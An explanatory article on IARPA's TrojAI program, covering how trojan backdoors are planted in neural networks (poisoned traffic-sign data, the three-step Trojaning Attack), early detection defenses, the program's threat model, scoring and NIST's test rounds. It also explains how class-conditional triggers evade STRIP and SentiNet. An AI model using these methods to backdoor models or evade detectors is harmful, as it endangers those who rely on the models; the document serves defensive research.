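# IARPA's TrojAI program and trojan detection as a research category

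## Hidden triggers in neural networks and what was known by 2019

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. TrojAI was a US government program that paid research teams to write software that inspects a finished model and estimates whether it contains a trojan. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced the program in 2019, started it in 2020 and closed it with a public Final Report in January 2026.

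IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and pays outside researchers to work on hard problems facing US intelligence agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is its older counterpart in the Department of Defense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST helped run the tests for TrojAI and hosted the public leaderboard.

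*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes research on backdoors at the program's start as "in its infancy". The research was indeed new, since the best-known attacks dated from 2017 and most of the defenses from 2018. But it had already produced a standard example, two quite different ways of planting a trojan, and at least half a dozen proposed defenses.

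### How a trojan gets into a model

A neural network that classifies images is a long calculation with up to millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs labeled examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence what the network learns.

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals issued jointly with IARPA, uses traffic signs to explain the danger of hidden triggers. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labeled "speed limit", to the training data of a self-driving car's sign classifier. After normal training, the network still classifies plain stop signs correctly, because nearly all its examples of them have the right label, but it has also learned to treat the yellow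 square as a mark of a speed-limit sign. The buyer tests the network on ordinary photographs, finds nothing wrong and installs it. If somebody later puts a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, the car drives through.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a trojan in a standard detection network using a set of 8,612 US traffic-sign images. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs and relabeled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trojaned network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. When the square was present, the trojaned network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

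The average accuracy on clean images slightly understates how much the attack degraded the network. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset most of that loss in the average. A buyer could notice the drop only by comparing the network with a backdoor-free one trained for the same task, and a buyer who had a backdoor-free network would have little need for the backdoored one.

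The 90.3% figure is an attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger for which the network produces the output the attacker wanted. If a network receives 200 photographs of stop signs with yellow squares and classifies 180 of them as speed limit signs, as the attacker intended, the rate is 90%. The other 20 count as failures for the attacker, whether the network recognizes the stop sign or mistakes it for a warning sign.

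A network can hold a second behavior without any visible addition. An attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the square, but the buyer usually fixes the architecture, so the trigger detector has to fit into the same weights as everything else. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of a trojaned sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. A trojan can therefore leave a trace inside the model, at least in simple cases, but someone who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to activate those neurons.

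The number of poisoned images needed to plant a trojan depends on the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, needed 250 poisoned images, 5% of one class, to get a success rate of about 90% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On another set of traffic signs, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, could not plant a trojan when they poisoned 10% of the target class or less.

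Training a neural network is expensive, so many users hire someone else to do it, or download a trained network and retrain its last layers for their own task. Either practice gives an attacker a chance to supply a trojaned network. Gu and colleagues tested the second by retraining the final layers of a trojaned US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network retrained from a clean US one. The trojan had survived, though in a much weaker form. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

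They also looked at how people obtained such models in 2017. In the most popular repository, 22 entries had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is the one its maker published. One well-known model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

Trojans are easy to confuse with general data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse overall or on some class. A test on clean data exposes that damage. The yellow-square attack uses the same access to the data but barely affects ordinary performance, so the buyer's test misses it. Trojans and data poisoning overlap because attackers usually plant trojans by poisoning the training data.

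An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to fool a trained model that nobody has tampered with. To fool such a sign classifier, the attacker has to search for a pattern of stickers that exploits one of its errors. With a trojan, the attacker first picks a trigger, such as a yellow square, and then trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". According to Chen and colleagues, a trojan attacker can choose any convenient trigger but must have some control over the training.

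Trojans differ clearly from natural weaknesses in origin, because someone inserts them deliberately, but the two are much harder to tell apart by the model's behavior. By 2017 researchers had made printable "adversarial patches" that fooled untampered networks across many different images, much as a trigger does. The U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged that adversarial examples can cause the same misclassifications as trojans, and said the only difference is that they are "natural". A detector that has only the finished model has no record of how it was trained, so it may flag an untampered model with a severe enough weakness.

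### Planting a trojan in somebody else's model

In the stop-sign example, the attacker tampers with the data before training. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, instead described an attacker who downloads a model that others trained honestly, alters it and republishes it. This is difficult because publishers seldom release their training data, and retraining on other data tends to degrade the model or fail to plant the trojan.

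Liu and colleagues got around this in three steps, which are easiest to follow for their face-recognition network:

1. They chose an outline for the trigger, such as the shape of a logo, and a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. They then adjusted the pixels inside the outline until the neuron's value was as high as they could get it.
2. They made substitute training data. For each person the network could recognize, they started from an average face and changed its pixels until the network was confident that it showed that person. Most of the results look nothing like the person, but they serve for retraining.
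3. They retrained the later layers on pairs of images. One image of each pair kept its own label, and the other was the same image with the trigger, labeled as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate.

Across five applications, including speech recognition and simulated driving, the procedure lowered ordinary test accuracy by an average of 2.35 points, and the attack succeeded about 97% of the time. An attack took minutes to hours on a laptop.

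The attacker has limited control over what the trigger looks like, because the network largely determines it. The team also tried starting from a logo they chose and looking for neurons that already responded to it. On the face network, this gave 65% accuracy on ordinary images and a 64% success rate, compared with 71.4% and 98.5% for a generated trigger. The attack still calls for a different kind of defense, because the original training data were clean and checking them would reveal nothing.

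The word "trojan" was applied to neural networks before *BadNets* and this paper, the usual starting points. The reference list of *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) includes a 2013 article by A. Geigel titled "Neural network trojan". In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava independently described a vendor who hides malicious functions in a network it sells.

### What the early defenses needed to see

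The most useful way to group the defenses of 2018 and early 2019 is by what the defender needs to use them. Some require the training data, some require an input that contains the trigger, and a few require little beyond the model itself.

A buyer who has the training images can use a method from Chen and colleagues to look for poisoned ones. A trojaned network may label an image "speed limit" because it shows a real speed-limit sign or because it shows a stop sign with a yellow square, and the activations (the values the network's neurons take) should differ between the two. Chen and colleagues collect the last-layer activations of all images with one label, compress them to ten numbers per image and split them into two clusters. Clean data also splits in two, so they then train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images they left out. If it classifies most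 of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned. On traffic signs with a similar, Post-it-like trigger, the method identified every poisoned image with no false alarms, both when 15% of the class was poisoned and when 33% was.

Tran and colleagues use the same difference but score each image, as

(( R(x) − R̄ ) · v )²

where R(x) is the list of activations for image x, R̄ is the average for its label, and v is the direction in which the activations vary most. A small group whose average sits far from the rest stretches the data toward itself, so v tends to point at the poison and the poisoned images get the highest scores. The defender deletes the top scorers and retrains. The paper proves that this works if the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poison and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group.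 With 5% poison that means 120σ², or about eleven standard deviations. This is a sufficient condition and a demanding one, and it gets harder to meet as the poison gets rarer. In the experiments the method often removed all the poisoned images, and after retraining the trigger caused at most about 1% more errors than in a clean network.

These results did not hold for every trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates the two groups poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The scoring method is still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code. Neither approach helps someone who has downloaded a model without its training data.

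A defender without the data can instead inspect inputs as they arrive. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of an image that most influences the network's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other, clean images. If the region is a yellow square and the network then labels those images as speed limit signs too, the square is probably a trigger. As a control, the method fills the same region with noise to check that the patch isn't simply covering up the object. It caught 96.22% of attacks on average and passed 95.36% of clean inputs, and it works on adversarial patches as well as trojans.

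*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with many other images and measures how much the network's predictions vary. Predictions for a clean stop sign change from one blend to the next, but they stay the same when the picture contains a strong trigger. The variation is measured by entropy, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, averaged over the blends, where yᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class and 1 when it is split evenly between two. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs by mistake, the method missed 0.46% of triggered inputs on average, though it missed 1.85% for one trigger on handwritten digits.

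Gao and colleagues also note that their method, like *SentiNet*, relies on the trigger working on any image. An attacker can evade both by training a trigger that works only on chosen classes, which requires adding training images of other signs that carry the square but keep their correct labels. A more basic limit is that both methods inspect the inputs to a deployed model, so they cannot detect a trojan before an input containing the trigger arrives.

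The remaining defenses work on the model with, at most, some clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the rest of the network. On traffic signs, this cut the success rate of an attack designed to cause any misclassification from 99% to 29%. But the method does not determine whether a model has a trojan, so a cautious user would have to apply it to every model, most of which would have no trojan. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, does test for a trojan, by searching for an unusually small change that makes the model assign every image to one class. According to Gao and colleagues, the evidence that it could tell trojaned models from clean ones came from six trojaned models and their clean counterparts.

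Most of these success rates are very high, and I would give little weight to the differences between them if I were choosing a defense in 2019.

Each team chose its own data, made its own trojans, and reported how well it detected them. *STRIP* includes a table comparing its error rates with those of *SentiNet*, with a footnote that the two come from different datasets.

### Scoring a detector

Comparing detectors fairly takes a common set of models and a common score. A TrojAI detector takes in a model and returns a probability p that the model is trojaned. The U.S. Army Research Office chose cross-entropy, also known as the log score, as the measure of accuracy. For one model it is

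−[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The score for a set of models is the average, and lower is better. A detector that answers 0.9 for a trojaned model scores 0.105 on it. The same answer for a clean model scores 2.303. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693, the score for guessing when half the models are trojaned. Confident mistakes are expensive: a detector that is 90% sure about each of four models, and right about three of them, averages 0.655, which is barely better than guessing.

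ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. For example, suppose a detector gives two trojaned models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. It wrongly ranks the trojaned model at 0.4 below the clean one at 0.6, but ranks the other three trojaned-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

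Cross-entropy can worsen even when AUC stays the same. If the same detector divided all its probabilities by ten, their ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change, but the cross-entropy would rise from 0.51 to 1.42, about twice that of guessing.

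## The 2019 call for proposals and the problem it defined

On May 2, 2019, the U.S. Army Research Office and IARPA published a call for proposals that gave backdoor researchers a common task. They had to estimate the probability that a finished neural network contained a trojan, with almost no information beyond the network itself. The details of the task determined which defenses were eligible.

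### From a draft to a program

IARPA posted a draft of the call for proposals on December 7, 2018 and gave industry until January 4 to comment, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018). On February 26, 2019, it held a Proposers' Day, a briefing for possible applicants, for TrojAI and SAILS, a program on attacks against privacy. In the invitation, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019), IARPA already promised tests on "thousands of real AIs".

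Applicants had four weeks after the final call was released to submit a three-page technical idea. The Army Research Office planned to invite the most promising applicants to submit full proposals by July 25, and to pick the winners around September 1. It expected to support eight to ten professors or industry researchers at a fifth of their time, equivalent to about two full-time people, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year.

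IARPA planned one base year and one optional year. In April 2019, Stacey Dixon, then IARPA's director, also said the program would last about two years, as Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019) reported. The 2018 draft allowed for follow-on work, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks*. Work started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA used that provision to add a second phase, which Reese and colleagues describe as covering more kinds of models and the removal of trojans as well as their detection. The last performer teams (the research groups that IARPA paid to build detectors) finished in December 2024, the month of the last test round. The program manager describes that final period in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

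Jeff Alstott was the first program manager. He later worked at the White House and became founding director of a technology and security policy center at the research organization RAND, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). Kristopher Reese was program manager by February 2024 and stayed in the job until the program ended.

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) names four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton Labs and the research institute SRI International. Their teams included researchers from Purdue, Indiana University, UC San Diego, Boston University and other universities. A separate group made the models and ran the tests: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon.

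### What the buyer has and lacks

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and what a defender can see. The defender in the call is a buyer or user who already has the complete model. This person can read its architecture, weights, source code and compiled program, and run it on any input. They may also have a few clean examples of the things it classifies, but they have no training data and no input that contains the trigger.

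The attacker may have poisoned the training data, or may have edited the model while a vendor stored it or sent it to the customer. A useful trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or an ordinary test would activate the trojan, and the attacker should be able to produce it when needed. A natural object can also be a trigger. IARPA gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, where a trojan makes the network classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

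Inspecting a finished model is a fallback for buyers who can't control its data or training. Protecting those earlier stages would be more direct, and Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* calls a completely secure supply chain the only guaranteed prevention. But the same press release quotes Kiran Karra, an engineer at the laboratory, as expecting that chain always to have holes. The Army Research Office similarly argued that nobody can check a crowdsourced data set with a billion items.

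Early press coverage blurred this point. The Federal News Network headline was about protecting training data, which a TrojAI detector would never see.

The Army Research Office reviewed the published defenses and explained why none of them solved its problem. Clustering and *SentiNet* required things that this buyer lacks. The search method in *Neural Cleanse* was closer to what the office wanted, but researchers had used it only on triggers that occupy fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower-left corner of every picture. TrojAI was to use triggers that behave like a sticky note on a stop sign, which shifts in the frame, tilts with the camera angle and darkens at dusk, so no fixed set of pixels contains it.

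Detectors also had to work fast. A submission had 24 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor to judge all the hidden models. That is about 14 minutes per model for 100 models, and less than a minute and a half for 1,000. The software had to judge each model separately, so it couldn't pick out the odd ones by comparing the hidden models with one another.

A detector was scored only on the probability it reported, so it could earn a perfect score without finding the trigger or identifying what the trojan did. The Army Research Office considered asking later for the affected classes as well, which for N classes means a probability for each of N × (N − 1) possible switches, or 20 for a network with five classes. But the basic task allowed methods that never reconstruct a trigger and only look for statistical anomalies in the weights.

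### What the call ruled out

A detector could not use the training data or the training logs. This rule excluded the clustering and spectral methods of 2018, which had some of the best results of the time, and pushed research toward the model's weights and its responses to inputs. Reese and colleagues mention some limited work on finding poisoned data, which was outside the program's initial scope.

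Humans could not take part in the test either. A tool did not qualify if it showed an analyst which part of an image had influenced the network's output and left the decision to them. Teams could still use human judgment while building a detector, and they could propose visualization tools as aids. Reese and colleagues also cite fairness, since people who could see the hidden models' inputs and outputs might spot the trojans by eye, and the program wanted automatic tools. An obvious response for a team with a thousand labeled models was to train a classifier that takes neural networks as input. Research that helps a person understand a single suspicious model could earn a score only indirectly.

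The ban on brute-force search covered methods that add every possible trigger to a valid image in turn. For example, a plain polygon in 100 positions, 100 shapes and 1,000 colors gives ten million candidates. At 1,000 images a second, trying each candidate on one image takes 2.8 hours, about twelve times the average time available per model when 100 models must be tested in 24 hours. The test team would also reject supporting data sets that amounted to a search done in advance. Guided search was welcome, however. A program can calculate how each pixel affects the output and use this to work step by step toward a change that alters the model's answer. This is the basis of trigger inversion, which looks for an input change that makes the model misbehave as a trojan would.

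Comparing the model with a trusted copy was also out of scope. A buyer who has such a copy can quickly detect any change with a checksum, which leaves no research problem. The rule meant that TrojAI did not cover signed files or records of a model's origin. These are an easy way to protect against someone who alters a model in transit, but not against a dishonest publisher or an honest one who trained on poisoned data.

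The call also barred methods that depend on knowing how the attacker inserted the trojan. The test team was to publish up to about 1,000 reference models, and the Army Research Office specified that the same process would generate both these and the hidden models. This made the rule hard to enforce, because a classifier trained on the reference models can pick up side effects of that process without its makers noticing. In the first stage, every trojan was to come from mislabeled training data. The office did not expect the insertion method to matter much for detection, but said that later stages might vary it if it did.

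The call barred the funded teams from inventing new trojans, and specifically mentioned trojans designed to evade detection. The test team could use any attack published by others. In computer security, people usually trust a defense after it has withstood attackers who know how it works, but no funded team in TrojAI had the job of attacking the detectors this way. A good score in a round is therefore much stronger evidence that a detector works against known attacks than that it works against an attacker who has read its source code, which IARPA wanted the teams to publish.

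### Halfway from guessing to perfect

A stage was complete when the detectors had closed half the distance between random guessing and a perfect score, which is 0 in cross-entropy. Guessing here means giving every model the same probability q, where q is the share of models in the set that contain trojans. The average score is then

−[ q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) ]

With q = 0.5 this is ln 2, or 0.693, and the pass mark is half of that, 0.347. With q = 0.02 it is 0.02 × 3.912 + 0.98 × 0.0202, or 0.098, and the pass mark is 0.049.

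A detector can meet the 0.347 threshold without being very confident. It passes if it assigns a probability of 71% to the right answer for every model. But confident errors raise the average loss quickly. In a set of 100 models, a detector that gives a trojaned model only a 1% chance of being trojaned adds 0.046 to its average loss, and eight such errors are enough to fail it even if the other 92 answers are perfect.

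The 0.049 mark is easy to misread because a detector that has learned nothing scores 0.098. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are trojaned, and a detector identifies ten of them with complete certainty and raises no false alarms. It gives each of the other 990 models about a 1% chance of being trojaned, the true rate among them. This detector scores 0.056 and fails, and it would have to identify 12 of the 20 to pass.

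TrojAI applied the rule in 2020, when it told participants in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* that the first round was complete under a threshold of 0.3465.

### The six example stages

The Army Research Office left the number of stages open and said it would set the details as the detectors improved. It gave six examples, which the last column of the table compares with the rounds that Reese and colleagues list.

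| Stage | Public models | Hidden test models | Classes | Clean examples per class | Type of model | Run as described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 100, 50% trojaned | 5 | 100 | Images | Yes, June 2020 |
| 2 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 2 | Images | No |
| 3 | 3, none trojaned | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 5 | 1 | Images | No |
| 4 | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 10 | 1 for most, 0 for some | Not stated | No |
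| 5 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 5 | Audio | No; no audio round took place |
| 6 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 5 | Text | No; text rounds had other settings |

The first round followed the call for proposals in detail. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the networks came in three architectures, the minimum number in the call, and the triggers were single-color polygons with up to 12 sides. Under the call, each trigger was to cover between 2% and 25% of the object, and NIST aimed for about 6% or 20%, give or take four percentage points.

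After that, the program no longer followed the plan. In the second round, in August 2020, the networks had 5 to 25 classes, and detectors got 10 to 20 clean images per class, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*. That is more classes than in example stage 2, but also many more clean images. The hidden set had 144 models, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* reports that half were trojaned.

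The fifth round introduced text models. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* covers 1,656 public models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Half of the 504 hidden models were again trojaned, according to the matching entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. This was the program's largest hidden set, so the planned tests on 1,000 models never happened. No round matched example stage 3, which had three clean reference models, but two detection rounds on large language models in 2024 came close, with 11 and 12 public models.

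The Army Research Office had also suggested moving on to question answering or game playing if classification was solved. The program tested question-answering models in September 2021 without waiting for that, and ran another round on image classifiers a year later.

The biggest departure was to keep trojans common. The test teams produced 19,264 models over the life of the program, and roughly half contained trojans. This was probably for a practical reason, since 1,000 public models at 2% would include only 20 trojaned ones for a detector to learn from. But the share of trojaned models affects how often a detector's flags are right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models with 500 trojaned, it flags 450 trojaned models and 50 clean ones, so nine flags in ten are right. With only 20 trojaned, it flags 18 trojaned models and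 98 clean ones, so about one flag in six is right. Most models a buyer inspects are presumably clean, so scores from balanced rounds overstate how useful a detector would be to that buyer.

### Adversarial examples as false alarms

The Army Research Office decided that adversarial examples were "not the object of interest" and would count as false positives. Because the task was to detect tampering, a detector would lose points for reporting a real, exploitable flaw in a clean model. A buyer deciding whether the model is safe to use might still want to know about that flaw.

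The office had several ideas for keeping such cases rare. Where possible, the test team would train its models with the latest techniques for resisting adversarial examples. Triggers would have a minimum size and would work from different angles and in different light, which natural weaknesses are less likely to do. In the first stage, one trigger would also make the model assign images of every class to the same wrong class, a condition that few accidental flaws would meet.

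These choices made the ground truth clearer but the test less realistic. A vendor's ordinary model may not have been trained against adversarial examples, so it could set off more false alarms than the clean models in a TrojAI round. The one-class rule also initially excluded triggers that work only on selected classes, which attackers could already use to evade *STRIP* and *SentiNet*.

The decision also reflected a hope at the Army Research Office that there might be a reliable way to tell trojans from adversarial examples. Both are errors in the boundary that a network draws between classes, but they might differ in shape. *Neural Cleanse* had worked on simple trojans because the planted change was more precise than the network's natural errors. In practice, false positives remained "a major issue" throughout the program, according to Reese and colleagues, who report that performers had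 to build filters to remove them. Many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications.

### One team and a public ranking

The call treated all the funded organizations as a single performer team whose members were "not competing against each other". Under the Army Research Office's procedure, everyone invited to write a full proposal would receive the other invitees' contact details and ideas, but not their budgets. The office would choose winners partly for how well their contributions fitted together, so a group could apply with a supporting technology that could not detect trojans by itself. The winners would hold weekly calls, share a Slack workspace, release code regularly and move to the next stage together.

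All performers were to see the scores as soon as the test team had them. The program soon had a public ranking as well, which the call had not mentioned. NIST's *Results* describes a table that lists each team by name with its lowest cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues describe a "competitive but transparent" environment, and NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) calls TrojAI a competition that anyone can join.

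The two arrangements conflict less than they seem to, because with a fixed pass mark every team can succeed, however well the others score. When NIST closed the first round, it congratulated all the participants and was pleased that "we collectively" had not overfitted to the hidden models. The public table also let outsiders test their detectors on the same terms, which a closed group could not have offered, although Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement from the wider research community.

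Still, a team climbs the ranking by improving its own detector on the current round's models, and gains nothing there from building a tool that helps the others. NIST warned that the scores apply only to the data set used and do not show a detector's general quality, which is easy to forget when reading a ranked list. It is hard to judge from outside whether the teams shared less because of the ranking. The best evidence would be their Slack and email records, which the call promised to make public after the program ended. The final report leaves the study of combining different teams' detectors to the test teams, which is one sign of how the work was divided.

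## The first image rounds and how NIST ran and scored the tests

A team listed as IceTorch had the best final result in TrojAI's first round. On July 24, 2020, NIST ran the team's detector on its own servers, testing it on 100 traffic-sign networks the team had not seen. NIST later tested it on another 100 that it had held back to check the first score. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the program's approach as two jobs, building reference sets of models and running a challenge on models that stay hidden. Later rounds kept most of this arrangement, so it affects how to interpret nearly every score the program produced.

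### The path of a submission

NIST held a rehearsal first. This "round 0" had 200 models, and NIST advises researchers not to use them.

To take part, a team registers with a named contact at its institution, whom NIST can call if a submission behaves strangely. The team then packs its detector and the libraries it needs into a container, a file that should run the same way on any machine. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST chose the Singularity format over the better-known Docker because Singularity containers run without administrator rights and are easy to copy and archive. Packing the software was a burden for some researchers, because academic code is usually written to run with its author watching and able to step in when it crashes, which wasn't possible in NIST's tests.

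According to NIST, the team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account, which the test server checks every few minutes. NIST used Google Drive because its rules did not allow the test server to accept incoming connections, so the server had to fetch the submissions itself.

NIST ran what Reese and colleagues call "somewhat untrusted code" on government hardware. To contain it, the host computer copied each container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the host and from other submissions, and disconnected the virtual machine from the internet before starting the detector. Disconnecting it also kept the detector from sending the hidden models to its developers. Each virtual machine initially had ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one graphics processor.

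NIST had two queues. The "smoke test" queue ran the container on two of the public models so that a team could find crashes quickly. The official queue ran it on the whole hidden set. NIST's *System Architecture* gives official runs a limit of 36 hours, which is 50% longer than the 2019 call had planned and allows about 22 minutes per model for a set of 100.

When the detector finished, the host collected its probabilities, calculated the scores and posted them on the public leaderboard. The detailed logs went only to the team, which could submit again after about 12 hours.

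A team that submits twice a day for a month gets about 60 scores on the same hidden models. It can keep every change that improves the score, including those that helped only by luck, and the leaderboard's main table shows only its best attempt. Reese and colleagues compare this to a "manual gradient ascent" on the test set. NIST therefore divided the models of most rounds into three sets. Teams could download the training set, with the right answers, while the test and holdout sets stayed on NIST's machines. NIST used the test set for the leaderboard scores. At first, it ran detectors on the holdout set only when a round closed, so teams got no feedback from it while they were still adjusting their detectors. NIST later kept all rounds open and used the holdout set whenever the test team wanted to check for overfitting.

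The server also ran official submissions on the public training models. A detector that did much better on those than on the hidden models had probably learned peculiarities of the public set.

In addition to judging models, an official submission eventually had to include a way to retrain itself on a new set of similar models, so that the software would stay useful after the round. Teams that weren't ready for this could use a separate "dev" track, which used the same hidden models without the software checks.

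### Invented signs on real streets

The test team needed more than a thousand networks for the first round, and it had to know which ones contained trojans. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the open-source tool that made it practical to build this set. The user specifies how to poison the data, which network architecture to train, the training settings and the number of models. The tool has two parts, datagen for the data and modelgen for the training.

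The team made the images by pasting invented traffic signs onto photographs of real roads. Each first-round network learned five signs from a set of 600. The software tilted each sign to imitate different viewing angles, rotated it by up to 30 degrees, shifted and resized it, and added noise, rain or fog. To plant a trojan, it put a colored polygon on some of the signs and changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted. Poisoned images made up either 10% or 50% of the target class, give or take five percentage points. All the public networks were more than 99% accurate on clean images.

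With synthetic images, the test team could generate as much data as it wanted and fully control the triggers. The images were less realistic, however, because the signs in each class are copies of a single drawing, while photographs of real objects vary far more. The team also trained each network from a different random starting point, so two clean networks for the same task could have very different weights. This made it harder to spot a trojan by comparing weights alone.

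NIST told participants that a software bug in the automated process had left four first-round models without any trigger, although they were labeled as poisoned. Two were in the training set and two in the test set. The bug did not affect the holdout set. Because the test set had only 100 models, a detector that correctly gives the two mislabeled test models a 1% chance of being trojaned adds 0.092 to its average loss, more than a quarter of the pass mark of about 0.347.

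NIST also designed the round as an experiment on what makes trojans hard to find. It varied the architecture, the trigger size and the share of poisoned images, and found no strong relationship between any of them and the cross-entropy scores. The same year, Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020) wrote in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* that nobody could yet describe how difficult TrojAI, or a similar DARPA challenge, was. So the test team relied on its judgment of what makes trojans hard to detect when it made the next rounds "harder".

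### Who passed the first round

On August 3, 2020, TrojAI published the holdout scores of the five containers that had already met the pass mark. NIST gives each 95% confidence interval as a single number, which the table shows as a margin on either side of the score.

| Team (date of run) | Cross-entropy on holdout set | 95% interval | ROC-AUC | Below 0.3465? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch (July 24) | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.971 | Yes |
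| IceTorch (July 27) | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.969 | Yes |
| Perspecta (July 25) | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.920 | Yes |
| trojaicy (July 25) | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.895 | No |
| Cassandra-XF (July 25) | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.895 | No |

IceTorch's result is strong. Even the upper end of its better container's interval, 0.323, is below the pass mark.

NIST concluded that the participants had collectively avoided overfitting, which is a generous reading of these scores. Two of the four teams had passed on the leaderboard but failed on new models from the same source, even though the new set had no mislabeled models. The scores don't prove that these two teams had overfitted, though. Their intervals start at 0.276 and 0.287, so both might have passed on a different set of 100 models. Likewise, Perspecta might have failed, since its interval reaches 0.398. A test with 100 models could identify a very good detector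 but could not reliably separate a narrow pass from a narrow failure.

### Triggers with conditions

The first-round triggers were global, as planned in the 2019 call. A trigger made the network label images from every class as the same wrong class, so a detector that searches for triggers has only five possible targets to consider in a five-class network.

In the second round, in August 2020, NIST raised the number of architectures from 3 to 22, and the triggers attacked one class, two classes or all of them. A class-conditional trigger might turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. To train this behavior, the test team added correctly labeled signs of other classes that carry the same polygon, which is the trick that defeats *STRIP* and *SentiNet*. Class-conditional triggers also take more computation to search for. In a network with 25 classes, a global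 trigger has 25 possible targets, while a trigger that turns one class into another has 600 possible pairs of source and target classes.

The same round introduced whole-image triggers, which the program called "instagram-triggers". The attacker applies a photo filter, such as a sepia tone, and the network misclassifies the sign. NIST used five filters, including Gotham and Nashville. They posed a problem for detectors that look for a small patch with an outsized effect on the classification, because a filter changes the whole picture.

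The program also made triggers that depend on location or color. A location-conditional trigger might work only on the lower left of a sign, and a color-conditional one might work only when the polygon is red. A detector can therefore test the right shape and still get no effect because the location or color is wrong. One network could hold up to four triggers. For example, a red polygon might change the network's prediction from class 2 to class 3, while a blue one changes it from class 2 to class 4.

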